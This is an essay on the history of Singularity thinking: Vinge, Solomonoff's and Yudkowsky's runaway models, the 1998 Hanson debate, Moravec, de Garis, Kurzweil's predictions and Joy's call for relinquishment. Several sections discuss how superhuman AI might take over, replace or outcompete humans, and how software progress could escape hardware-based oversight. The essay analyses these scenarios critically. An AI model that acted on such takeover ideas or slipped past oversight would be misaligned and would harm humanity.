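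Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence with computers was probably an easier route to superhuman intelligence than building AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in the human brain. This work was also well under way, mostly among engineers who weren't aiming for superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test. He suggested admitting teams of people and computers to chess tournaments, designing programs that take guidance from their users as well as giving it, and treating a group on a local network as a single combined organism. He also imagined later connecting computers to the brain. Even a link of 100 bits a second would help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only through menus. A link to the optic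 nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place a vast number of electrodes very precisely. He thought the internet was progressing fastest and might bring on the Singularity before anything else.

He had hoped this list would include some clearly safer approaches, and he admitted that it hadn't. A reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans also evolved over millions of years in which competition was deadly, whereas a machine built from scratch might be much gentler. In a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) repeated this worry in the words of his friend Mike Gannis, who said that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only one person to go first, and patted himself on the chest.

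Vinge still favoured amplification in 2005. He thought it might help researchers keep up with events as the runaway approached, even if it did not slow those events. Since nobody could ban secret military work, he wanted more public research, with benefits for as many people as possible. That would make a small elite less likely, but it would not remove the danger that Gannis described and might even give more people the means to bring it about.

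Vinge ended the 1993 paper with doubts about the good outcome as well. He argued that a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble a repeating tape loop, while one that kept growing would eventually have little fellow-feeling for the person it had been. If minds could be copied and merged, it might also be unclear who had survived. He concluded that the new era would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil".

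### The runaway in numbers

Vinge did not calculate how fast the runaway would be, but Solomonoff had published a mathematical model eight years earlier. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) began with a machine that could solve problems about as well as a person in a few fields, including computer science. Training the first one would be expensive, but copying it would be cheap because its memory could be transferred, so within about ten years there might be ten thousand copies, roughly matching the whole community of computer scientists. The cost of computing was halving every four years or so, and with twice as many researchers it would halve in two.

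He expressed this in two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, and the first equation says that money buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. The second says that computing gets cheaper in proportion to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, which makes x double every four years if the community stays the same size. Together the equations give:

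dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Because of the squared term in this equation, once c is large, a community twice as large grows four times as fast, and c reaches infinity on a definite date. In ordinary exponential growth, a community twice as large grows only twice as fast and never becomes infinite.

How soon infinity is reached depends on the spending. If R is 1, a year's budget would buy a second research community at the starting price, and Solomonoff calculated that infinity would come after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51. (Solving the equation exactly gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.) The middle case matches his guess that hardware equal to ten thousand brains cost $100 billion in 1985, would cost $100 million by 2025, and would receive $10 million a year after that. This puts the infinity in about 2036. The community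 would take more than five years to double in size and then grow fiftyfold in the next five and a half, so little of the growth would be visible halfway through.

Solomonoff did not believe the infinity his equations produced. He wrote that such a result usually means the equations no longer hold, and that the weak point was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling steadily, since the fall so far had required one radically new technology after another. He still thought hundredfold growth in eleven years was very likely. People would then have to absorb something like relativity, cars, rockets, the atomic bomb, lasers and computers in a single year.

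Hardware prices fell faster than he assumed. If Moravec's figure for the brain is right, ten thousand $699 graphics cards from 2020 would have supplied the necessary computing power for about $7 million. But the model applies only once each of those machines can do a computer scientist's work, which hardware alone doesn't guarantee.

Yudkowsky made the idea simpler and more dramatic in 1996, in the essay in which he urged people to bring the Singularity about. Computer speed doubles every two years, he wrote. Suppose that the researchers are themselves machines and run on the computers they design. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, and the work after that in six months. The total time is:

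2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

Computing power would be infinite four years after machines reached human level. Infinitely many doublings would fit into those four years because each would take half as long as the one before. This assumes that every doubling requires the same amount of thought, two years of time as the researchers experience it, no matter how many doublings came before.

Each doubling might instead need k times as much work as the last. The researchers still become twice as fast each time, so each doubling takes k/2 times as long as the one before. The total time is 4/(2 − k) years if k is less than 2, and grows without limit if k is 2 or more.

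| Work for each doubling, compared with the last (k) | Time for the first four doublings, in years | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| The same (1) | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| One and a half times (1.5) | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 8 years |
| Twice (2) | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Never |
| Two and a half times (2.5) | 2, 2.5, 3.1, 3.9 | Never |

So the runaway can continue if the difficulty increases somewhat, but not if it increases a lot. At exactly 2, the machines' growing speed only keeps progress at the old rate, and above 2, progress slows even though the machines keep getting faster.

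The sum also fails if any part of the work can't be sped up. In Yudkowsky's series, the tenth doubling takes about a day and a half. The twentieth takes two minutes, in which someone would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips. If manufacturing always took three months, no doubling could take less than that. Progress could then approach eight times its old speed, but it would never become infinitely fast.

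Extropians raised practical objections. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a message of 18 November 1996, Eugene Leitl answered that chips were already in "the saturation zone", that memory access speed was hardly rising, and that bloated software used up most of the hardware gains. He added that the technological Singularity meant only a future different enough to be unpredictable, not a mathematical singularity.

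By September 1998, Yudkowsky himself was saying that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, and that it did not describe a plausible situation. He thought it was too pessimistic in one respect, because it ignored improvements in the quality of thought. Later, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he rejected the idea that faster computers by themselves would greatly speed up the engineers at Intel. He guessed that with much more advanced machines they might double chip performance every seventeen months instead of every eighteen, since computing speed was not what limited their research.

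### The discussion of 1998

*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) describes a debate about Vinge's version of the Singularity alone. Hanson set it up because he thought people talked about the Singularity constantly but rarely stayed on one point long enough to test it. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Good, Minsky, Moravec and Drexler were among those who did not. Vinge replied to each comment, and the argument continued on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September.

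Vinge noted that people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. This group mostly accepted that this was possible, but objected to his claim that what came afterwards would be unknowable. Hanson thought that a creature with human powers of abstraction, unlike a goldfish, could understand a greater mind at least in general terms. Vinge said his intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he now defended a milder one, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past.

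Hanson accepted this but questioned the timing. Most people, he wrote, would grant that superhuman machines might appear and transform the world sometime in the next billion years. Vinge expected them within decades, and the transformation within a few years of that. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, understood the argument as a claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, whether brains or chips. If economic growth is a fair measure of progress, two periods of history contradict this. Growth accelerated enormously over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, while brains ran at the same speed. Over the following century computers became vastly faster, and growth hardly changed.

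Another list member replied that many things affect progress, and that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total thinking power to have a noticeable effect, but would be most of it in a few decades. Hanson answered that even if growth then followed computing power, the economy would double about every two years, which might not be as fast as Vinge had in mind.

The reply greatly weakens the point about computers, because the machines of the 1990s calculated for researchers but did not replace them. Hanson's point about brains is harder to answer, because something other than the speed of thought had driven growth for most of history, such as the number of people and what they had already learned. But that does not count against Solomonoff, whose model makes progress depend on the number of researchers. Machines could multiply much faster than people.

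Hanson replied that, as far as he knew, adding researchers had not shortened the doubling time of computer hardware in proportion, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He thought this was because people make the easiest improvements first. Computers had been making engineers "smarter" for decades, but Moore's law had not accelerated, because the engineers' design tasks had become harder. In the doubling series, this means that k is more than 1. If research effort had doubled with every doubling of chip speed, and the doubling time had stayed the same, k would be exactly 2. Nobody in the discussion produced the figures needed to settle the question.

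The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made the shortest objection. *Singularity: remarks on Benford's comments*, a list member's response, quotes it in full: "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". He meant that something always resists a real process, such as a power failure or the anger of the people left behind. Anyone who got ahead would still need everyone else for physical protection and supplies.

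Vinge agreed that nothing had to become infinite. He was curious what form the resistance would take, and suspected that some supposed barriers were misconceptions. But he thought the superhumans would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend on those who stayed behind. Benford was right about the mathematics, but resistance does not determine how far growth goes before it stops. Ten doublings would make the machines a thousand times faster, and even if growth stopped there, the reasons to worry about them would remain.

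More objected that institutions would slow a superintelligence down. He had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he saw no reason why it should immediately raise its own intelligence, since people had not managed to raise theirs. Even a superintelligence, he argued, would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". Vinge replied that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one, but he still expected a very fast one. The worst case he could imagine was a sudden takeoff during an arms race between two governments, each believing that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good. They would take greater and greater risks in the last hours of the race, and he wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

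The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether superintelligent machines would take over. He argued that people and bacteria both have a claim to be the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly need different things. Vinge liked the comparison and suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. He added that, unfortunately, some second- and third-rate ones might stay behind on Earth.

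The participants lacked a definite theory to argue about. Yudkowsky, whom Hanson quotes in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, thought Vinge was right but too abstract, and that a debate needed "a specific model using challengeable assumptions". Hanson eventually gave up and concluded that Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than that superhuman minds would bring big changes, and that Vinge's opinions on how soon and how fast were not part of the concept.

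### How the Singularity might not happen

Vinge had always allowed that he could be wrong. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he mentioned Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against thinking machines, and a dispute about hardware at a 1992 workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines. Most participants thought computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believed, which could leave computers ten orders of magnitude short. In that case, he wrote, hardware would stop improving early in the 21st century because engineers could not automate the design work. There would be a golden age with very powerful machines, but none would ever wake up, and progress would end.

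By 1998 Vinge thought software was the more likely obstacle. He proposed a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the power of its hardware. Each doubling of hardware would then add the same fixed amount to what software could do, so decades of exponential growth in chips would bring only steady, unspectacular gains. He admitted he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software. In his 2003 notes, he called the failure to manage software complexity the strongest argument against the Singularity and regretted leaving it out ten years earlier.

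He also said that evidence against the Singularity would include the continued failure of large software projects and, he added in his 2005 talk, demand for faster hardware falling behind Moore's law. The more useful sign was how people made software. If it remained ordinary engineering, with every step specified in advance, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If the most powerful systems came from unpredictable, biological methods, the Singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe such systems in terms borrowed from animals.

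He wrote this in 1998, and AlexNet won its contest in 2012. Developers now train the leading AI systems on examples instead of specifying their behaviour line by line, and they often cannot predict what a system will do. This was the most specific of Vinge's tests, and the result favoured the Singularity. However, it rules out only one way the Singularity could fail to happen, because trained systems could still run into other limits.

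Vinge saw catastrophe as the other possibility, and thought the peace of the 1990s might be a short pause before weapons of mass destruction became widely available. In 2005 he called the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon", though by no means certain, and warned that it could itself be a catastrophe. Much would depend on its speed. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, in which the whole transition might take less than 100 hours and, like an earthquake, give no obvious warning. A soft takeoff would last years, and in his 2003 notes he had put it at decades or even more than a century.

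### The feedback in 2026

For most of the time since 1993, nobody could test Vinge's central premise because AI did too little AI research for anyone to measure its effect. METR's study of Anthropic has changed that. The AI Futures Project estimated from the study that AI is multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. If that is right, Hanson's observation that faster computers had not accelerated progress no longer holds, at least at Anthropic.

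The process differs from the one people imagined in the 1990s. Solomonoff and Yudkowsky both expected feedback through cheaper or faster hardware, which would require manufacturing new chips each time. At Anthropic, AI mainly improves other software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* starts from ordinary improvements in AI software that lead to further ones, and assumes no sudden jump in ability. People also still work alongside the machines, so the present speed-up comes partly from the amplification Vinge hoped for and partly from AI.

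A single figure of 1.7 is not enough to tell whether progress will run away. If the next advance takes 1.7 times as much work as the last, the help from AI only offsets the extra work, and progress continues at the old speed. On METR's index the speed nearly doubled, so greater difficulty has not cancelled the gain so far. But the pace has changed this way only once, and a single improvement in research methods could cause that without leading to another. A runaway would require the pace to rise again because the new systems are better researchers than those that built them. Test scores are also an indirect measure of how much better a system has become at research.

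More's objection also has a modern form. Researchers need to run experiments, which occupy computers for hours or weeks no matter how quickly an AI thinks of them. More efficient experiments would reduce the delay, but any part of it that stays fixed would limit the speed of progress, as the three months of manufacturing do in the doubling series.

The evidence also bears on Vinge's view that a ban must fail. Forethought notes that most proposals for governing AI rely on hardware. For example, governments would track who owns the chips, or require safety tests for any system trained with more than a certain amount of computing. This gives them a way to check on rivals, which Vinge did not consider. But if AI improves mainly through software, a developer could make a much more capable system without crossing the threshold, and such measures would soon be out of date for the leading companies.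 Regulators would then have to follow the research inside each company, which is much easier to hide than a building full of chips.

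## Replacement, merger or war: Moravec, de Garis, Kurzweil and Joy

Vinge imagined superhuman machines killing people, using them as components or leaving them behind, but he would not say which was likely. Other well-known writers of the period were more definite. Moravec and Minsky expected machines to succeed the human race and thought of them as its children. De Garis expected people to go to war over whether to build them. Kurzweil, who reached by far the largest audience, expected people and machines to merge. In 1998 a conversation with him frightened Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who later wrote one of the most widely read warnings of the time.

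### Machines as children

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec looked forward to machines replacing humanity. He argued that for most of the history of life, parents passed on little except their genes, but people also hand down knowledge through speech, writing and tools. That knowledge accounts for most of the difference between a modern engineer and a Stone Age hunter. Machines that could maintain and improve themselves could carry on the knowledge without the genes. Moravec regarded them as humanity's descendants because they would inherit what he valued most in it.

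Moravec thought that people who did not want to stay behind could upload their minds to computers. In the operation he described, a robot surgeon scans a thin layer of the patient's brain and writes a program that behaves in the same way. The patient, who is awake, presses a button to switch between the layer and the program. When he can't feel any difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next, until the skull is empty and the mind is running in a computer. Moravec held that a person is a pattern and survives as long as the pattern is preserved. Readers who think a person is a particular living brain will conclude that the operation kills the patient.

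In his later book *Robot*, Moravec was less hopeful about people who kept their bodies. Joy quoted one passage at length in his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). In that passage, Moravec wrote that after the isthmus of Panama joined the two Americas, northern mammals with slightly more effective metabolisms and nervous systems eliminated almost all the southern marsupials in a few thousand years. He argued that in a completely free market, superior robots would do the same to people without meaning any harm. Robot companies competing for matter, energy and space would drive the prices beyond what any human could afford. Governments could prevent this by taxing the companies, and people might then live "in high style" on the proceeds, "perhaps for a long while".

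Moravec's analogy is looser than he made it sound, since armadillos and opossums spread from South America to North America and still live there. His economic argument is stronger, because it holds even if no machine is hostile. As a remedy, he wanted people to pass laws requiring the robot companies to be "nice", but people would have to enforce those laws against companies much cleverer than themselves.

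Moravec gave a timetable in April 2000 at a Stanford University symposium, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*. He planned to have a robot vacuum cleaner that could map a house by itself before 2010. A first generation of general-purpose robots, with roughly the abilities of a lizard, might appear as soon as 2010, and a second, able to learn and comparable to a mouse, about ten years later. A third generation would rehearse its actions in a simulation of the world, and a fourth would add abstract reasoning. He expected all this to take thirty or forty years. Vacuum cleaners that map rooms did go on sale around 2010, but robots that can do a wide range of chores are still uncommon. He expected abstract reasoning to come last and to build on a robot's working knowledge of its surroundings, but it came earlier than he expected, in language models that have no bodies.

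Minsky reached a similar view by considering the limits of the brain. In the October 1994 *Scientific American* he asked whether robots would inherit the Earth, and answered yes, "but they will be our children". He cited experiments suggesting that people commit about two bits a second to lasting memory. At that rate, someone who learned for twelve hours a day for a hundred years would store about three billion bits, less than a compact disc could hold. Minsky thought people would first repair their brains, then extend them and finally replace them, and that minds made of faster parts could think a million times as fast. He saw no reason to assume that evolution had ended with human beings.

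Ten years earlier, Minsky had warned that people don't know their own wishes well enough to hand them to a powerful machine. Calling the machines children doesn't remove that difficulty. Human children usually care about their parents, who share their biology and raise them, but a machine would have whatever goals its makers managed to give it. Joy thought it far more likely that robots "would in no sense be our children".

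### De Garis's war

De Garis did not expect people to step aside so calmly. He was an Australian who spent most of the 1990s at a laboratory in Kyoto, trying to evolve neural networks on special hardware and combine them into an artificial brain. He called godlike machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and used physics to estimate their powers. He calculated that a machine the size of an asteroid could perform about 10^40 operations per second if it stored a bit on each atom and switched the bits as fast as atoms allow. That is a trillion trillion times his estimate for the human brain, about 10^16. Such a machine might care about people as little as people care about insects.

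De Garis thought that whether to build artilects would become the dominant political question of the 21st century. "Cosmists" would want to build them, as a kind of religious duty or as humanity's next step. "Terrans" would want to stop them, because even a small risk of extermination would be too high. Other people would try to become artilects by adding components to their brains, and Terrans would come to see them as enemies too. He described the conflict most fully in *The Artilect War* (2005), where he argued that the Terrans would have to attack before the first artilect was finished, since they would have no chance afterwards. The Cosmists would know this and arm themselves. He expected the war late in the century and thought it would kill billions of people, an estimate he reached by extending the rise in deaths from major wars since Napoleon's time.

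This estimate is the weakest part of the argument, because no war since 1945 has come close to the Second World War's death toll. The scenario also depends on how fast the machines improve. In a hard takeoff like the one Vinge feared, lasting less than 100 hours, the Terrans would have no time to organise. If the machines improved slowly over decades, opponents could try laws, treaties and strikes long before they needed an army. De Garis's war requires a speed between these two, with the danger obvious and politics having already failed.

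De Garis went on building artificial brains and publicly called himself a Cosmist, although the prospect of the war horrified him. Unlike Moravec, he did not assume that people would accept being replaced by machines. Their possible resistance is also a reason to question Vinge's claim that no ban could hold. If a large part of humanity believed that a project would kill them, they might stop it by force even after their governments had failed to agree on a treaty.

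### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil made his name as an inventor, notably of a machine that read printed text aloud to blind people. He began collecting data on technology around 1980 because he had noticed that inventions mostly fail because of bad timing. He based three books on the data. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* came out in 1990, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* followed in 1999, and *The Singularity Is Near* appeared in 2005.

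For the first book he worked out how many moves ahead a program must look to play chess like a world champion, and estimated that special chess computers would be fast enough to do this in 1998. As he told the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), this was a year too late. It was a good forecast, much better than that of the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

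In the later books Kurzweil generalised the method into a "law of accelerating returns". He was still calling it "Kurzweil's law" in a talk of June 1995, printed as *Turing's Prophecy* (2001). According to this law, the power of information technology grows exponentially, and the rate of growth itself rises, because people use each generation of technology to build the next. His example in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) is that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2004 they designed them on computers, which worked out many of the details, and built them in automated factories.

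Any single technology eventually stops improving. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, argued that when this happens, researchers come under pressure to find a replacement, and a new period of rapid growth begins. Engineers in the 1950s could not make vacuum tubes any smaller, so they turned to transistors. He traced the trend back to the punched-card machines of the 1890 US census. He counted integrated circuits, the subject of Moore's law, as the fifth technology and expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth. He also expected computing to reach an ultimate physical limit, but not until late in the 21st century.

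By his figures, computing power per dollar doubled every three years at the start of the 20th century, every two years in the middle and every year at the end. He believed that the pace of technological change in general was doubling every decade. From this Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, concluded that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The figure seems to come from counting each decade at the pace it reaches by its end:

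10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years

Counting each decade at its starting pace gives half as much, and a smooth increase gives about 14,800 years. All three totals are so large that the choice hardly affects his conclusion. The doubling is much more doubtful, since there is no agreed unit of technological change.

The law has been half right about computing, where growth can be measured. Growth stayed exponential but stopped speeding up. If it had kept accelerating, the doubling time would have fallen well below a year by now. For the fastest supercomputers it stayed above a year, and Kurzweil's forecast for the $1,000 computer failed. The argument about replacements is also weaker than a law. Four successful replacements show that engineers have been good at finding new technologies, but pressure to find another can't guarantee that one exists.

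The law was less accurate in medicine, which Kurzweil thought had become an information technology once biologists could read genes. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medical progress would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, so that anyone who survived until then might live indefinitely. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029.

### Merging with the machines

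Kurzweil defined the "Singularity" as a future period in which technological change is so fast and far-reaching that it irreversibly alters human life. During that period, people would combine the knowledge, skills and quirks of their brains with the power of their computers. Vinge's Singularity, by contrast, begins when something more intelligent than people appears. Kurzweil put the two events sixteen years apart. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecasts that AI would "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029 and that people who merged with it would be a billion times more intelligent by 2045.

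Kurzweil thought the merger would happen because the machines would come from people. Researchers would scan the brain, work out how each region operates and build AI on the same principles, while small devices inside the body and brain would extend human thought. The new intelligence would be "one civilization" with the old, rather than one of two sides, as it was for Moravec and de Garis. This was also his main reason for expecting it to be friendly. He said that the best way to give future intelligence good values was for present civilisation to have them, but admitted that this was not foolproof.

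So far, AI has not developed in the order Kurzweil's argument requires. Developers built today's most capable systems without first reverse-engineering the brain, and nobody has a network of tiny machines linking their cortex to a computer. Kurzweil could reply that a system trained on human writing is a product of human civilisation. That may well help, but it is a much weaker connection than sharing a brain. If machines surpass people before people can merge with them, there will be two sides for a time, and Kurzweil's reasons for confidence don't apply to that period.

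### How well he predicted

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in enough detail that others could check it. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov, who admired Kurzweil, listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108 predictions for that year. He considered 89 of them entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. By October he was counting 147 predictions and rated 127 of them correct or essentially correct, which is the basis of his claim to be 86% accurate.

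Outsiders were less impressed with Kurzweil's predictions. Alex Knapp wrote in *Forbes* that most of them were wrong. *The New Atlantis* named as its favourite the forecast that faster computers would have kept the economy growing, because the year Kurzweil had made it for turned out to be one of deep recession.

Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, tried a more systematic method. He divided the text into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to mark each as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. He had first graded ten random predictions himself and thought five were at least partly true. Nine volunteers worked for him directly, and a separate group worked through Youtopia, a volunteering website. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own accuracy.

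In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019 and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 judgements. The instructions, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, told them to ignore the pandemic and how bold or trivial a prediction was, so "People will breath oxygen" would have counted as true. Ignoring the pandemic made a difference because Kurzweil had expected most teaching and most meetings to be online in 2019, and they moved online a few months later because of a pandemic he had not foreseen. All the volunteers agreed on five predictions, and they marked all five false. Kurzweil did especially badly on virtual reality.

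| Grader | Year predicted | Number of predictions | Right or nearly right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

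Much of the difference comes from the meaning of ordinary words. Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboards, and counted this as correct because music players and cameras contain computers. He had said that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used". When critics disputed this, he pointed to certain memory chips and image sensors, although a market survey forecast that such chips would make up only about 6% of the non-memory market even by 2015. He also gave himself some leeway on dates, arguing that the book made its predictions by decade.

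The score also depends on how graders divide the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list treats this as two predictions, so Kurzweil gets one wrong and one right, and the right one is trivial. Several other predictions follow from Moore's law and tend to be true or false together. The volunteers could also be wrong about the facts, since some may not have known that a product already existed. The 7% score mentioned earlier comes from a different list of Kurzweil's predictions, on Wikipedia.

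The volunteers' scores probably better reflect how a reader in 1999 would have understood the book's predictions. They don't show that Kurzweil was worse than other people, because nobody gave the same test to another forecaster of the time. His successes also need to be compared with what already existed when he made the forecasts. Kurzweil's admirers often cite his 1990 forecast of a worldwide network for information and shopping, but IEEE Spectrum pointed out that the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals in 1987 to look up telephone numbers and chat with strangers.

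Kurzweil was too optimistic about new hardware and biology, but did better on software. He expected chips made of carbon nanotubes by 2019, and manufacturers still use silicon. He also expected wide use of large parallel neural networks, along with speech recognition and translation good enough for everyday conversation. These arrived, mostly in the last few years before 2019.

This is some reason to take his date for human-level AI more seriously than his average score would suggest. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he kept to 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. He also has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass as human by 2029. One reader of the volunteers' results thought everything would most likely take twice as long as Kurzweil expects, which would move the date he gave in 1999 from 2029 to 2059. AI has recently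 developed much faster than that. Burden et al. recall that the British astronomer Martin Rees, in *Our Final Century*, placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". Some professional forecasters, such as the AI Futures Project, now expect AI to outdo the best human researchers two years before Kurzweil's date for human-level AI.

### Joy's alarm

Joy had helped write the Berkeley version of Unix and create the programming language Java, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He met Kurzweil by chance in the autumn of 1998, in a hotel bar at a conference where both were speaking. Joy was sitting with Searle, who had just been on a panel with Kurzweil, and Kurzweil and Searle resumed their argument. Kurzweil said people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle said this was impossible because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always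 thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record and took home part of the unpublished *Age of Spiritual Machines*.

Joy was most troubled by a passage Kurzweil had quoted that imagined two outcomes. In the first, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society becomes so complicated that turning them off "would amount to suicide". In the second, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs everyone else. Kurzweil revealed on the next page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered him criminally insane but could not dismiss his reasoning. The first outcome is hard to guard against because it could happen without machines rebelling or anyone making a foolish choice.

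Joy worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robotics, because he thought all three could produce things that copy themselves. One self-copying robot or microbe can become many, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas an individual or small group might be able to misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. Joy had thought that computers would stop improving around 2010. After learning in 1999 of progress in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit parts, he expected computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as those of 2000, a doubling every 18 months.

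Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up technologies that are too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He rejected defensive shields because he expected them to be at least as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop. His model was the US decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international conventions of 1972 and 1993. Inspectors would have to visit companies as well as military sites and check activity online. Scientists would swear an oath like the one doctors take, and report violations even if they suffered greatly for it. Joy admitted that this would be harder than controlling nuclear weapons, because companies were developing the new technologies for profit and the same work had both peaceful and dangerous uses.

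The precedent is weaker than Joy made it appear, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Joy was also vague about AI. He named no line of research in robotics or computer science that people should stop, and most of the dangers his essay describes in detail are plagues and runaway nanomachines.

### The answers to Joy

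Moravec replied at the Stanford symposium in the month the essay appeared. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had organised the event, and Joy, Kurzweil and the writer Kevin Kelly took part. Kelly recalled in a post on The Technium, which had the same title as the symposium, that "the question was serious". Moravec argued that the features Joy feared made control hopeless. He said that if people can develop a technology on a small scale and without special materials, the chance of stopping it is "essentially zero", especially when every small improvement helps one company grow at another's expense. He expected societies to develop defences after the first attacks, as organisms evolved immune systems, with a thousand times as many people working on a cure as had worked on the disease. This assumes that the first attack leaves enough people alive to respond.

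Max More answered Joy in May 2000 in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. Six billion people would never agree to give up the technology's benefits, he wrote, so a partial ban would disarm the responsible and leave the technology to the malicious. He argued that open societies should instead move faster and build defences first. He found Kurzweil's picture of a gradual merger more plausible than Moravec's "apartheid of human and machine", and complained that Joy had ignored it. Joy had in fact discussed Kurzweil's picture, and had asked whether people who downloaded themselves into machines would still be human.

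More also disagreed with Joy about what was worth protecting. He called ageing and death a "serial extinction" that was already happening, and held that every delay to medical technology meant more deaths. He wrote that relinquishment might not be the right choice even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate". Evidence about feasibility could not settle this part of the dispute. Someone who expects to die of old age within fifty years has a reason to accept risks that a person thinking mainly of future generations would refuse.

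The best-known sceptics doubted that the machines would come at all. Michael Dertouzos, who directed the computer science laboratory at MIT, objected that faster chips need not be smarter. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* reports that he also thought people were too bad at foreseeing consequences to choose which technologies to give up, since they could not agree even in hindsight whether cars had been a good thing. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, Raj Reddy, the founder of the Robotics Institute where Moravec worked, predicted that none of it would happen because society would not invest billions of dollars in robots that exceed human abilities. Investors have since put hundreds of billions into AI, though far more into software and data centres than into robots.

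Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, accepted that Joy had raised real problems but thought he misunderstood how technology develops. He had written that humanity was entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". They replied that courts, markets, protest movements and governments all acted as brakes. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer had promised uranium-powered homes and cars. In 1974 experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100. Genetically modified food had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s until consumers and farmers turned against it. Their examples show that society can slow a technology that many people distrust or that proves expensive. AI has spread faster than nuclear power or genetically modified food, probably because people find it useful before they see any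 harm in it.

Kurzweil's reply, in October, was the most sympathetic. He wrote that he shared Joy's concerns and had "played a role" in bringing them to Joy's attention. When other critics said the dangers were impossible, he often defended Joy. But he thought that abandoning whole fields such as nanotechnology would deny treatment to millions of sick people and drive the work underground, where terrorists might have it to themselves. He accepted only "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as not building machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. He thought any self-copying machine should have to fetch its instructions from a secure central computer. He also wanted regulators, professional ethics and technical defences. He took some comfort from computer viruses, whose damage he estimated at less than a thousandth of the benefits of computers and networks.

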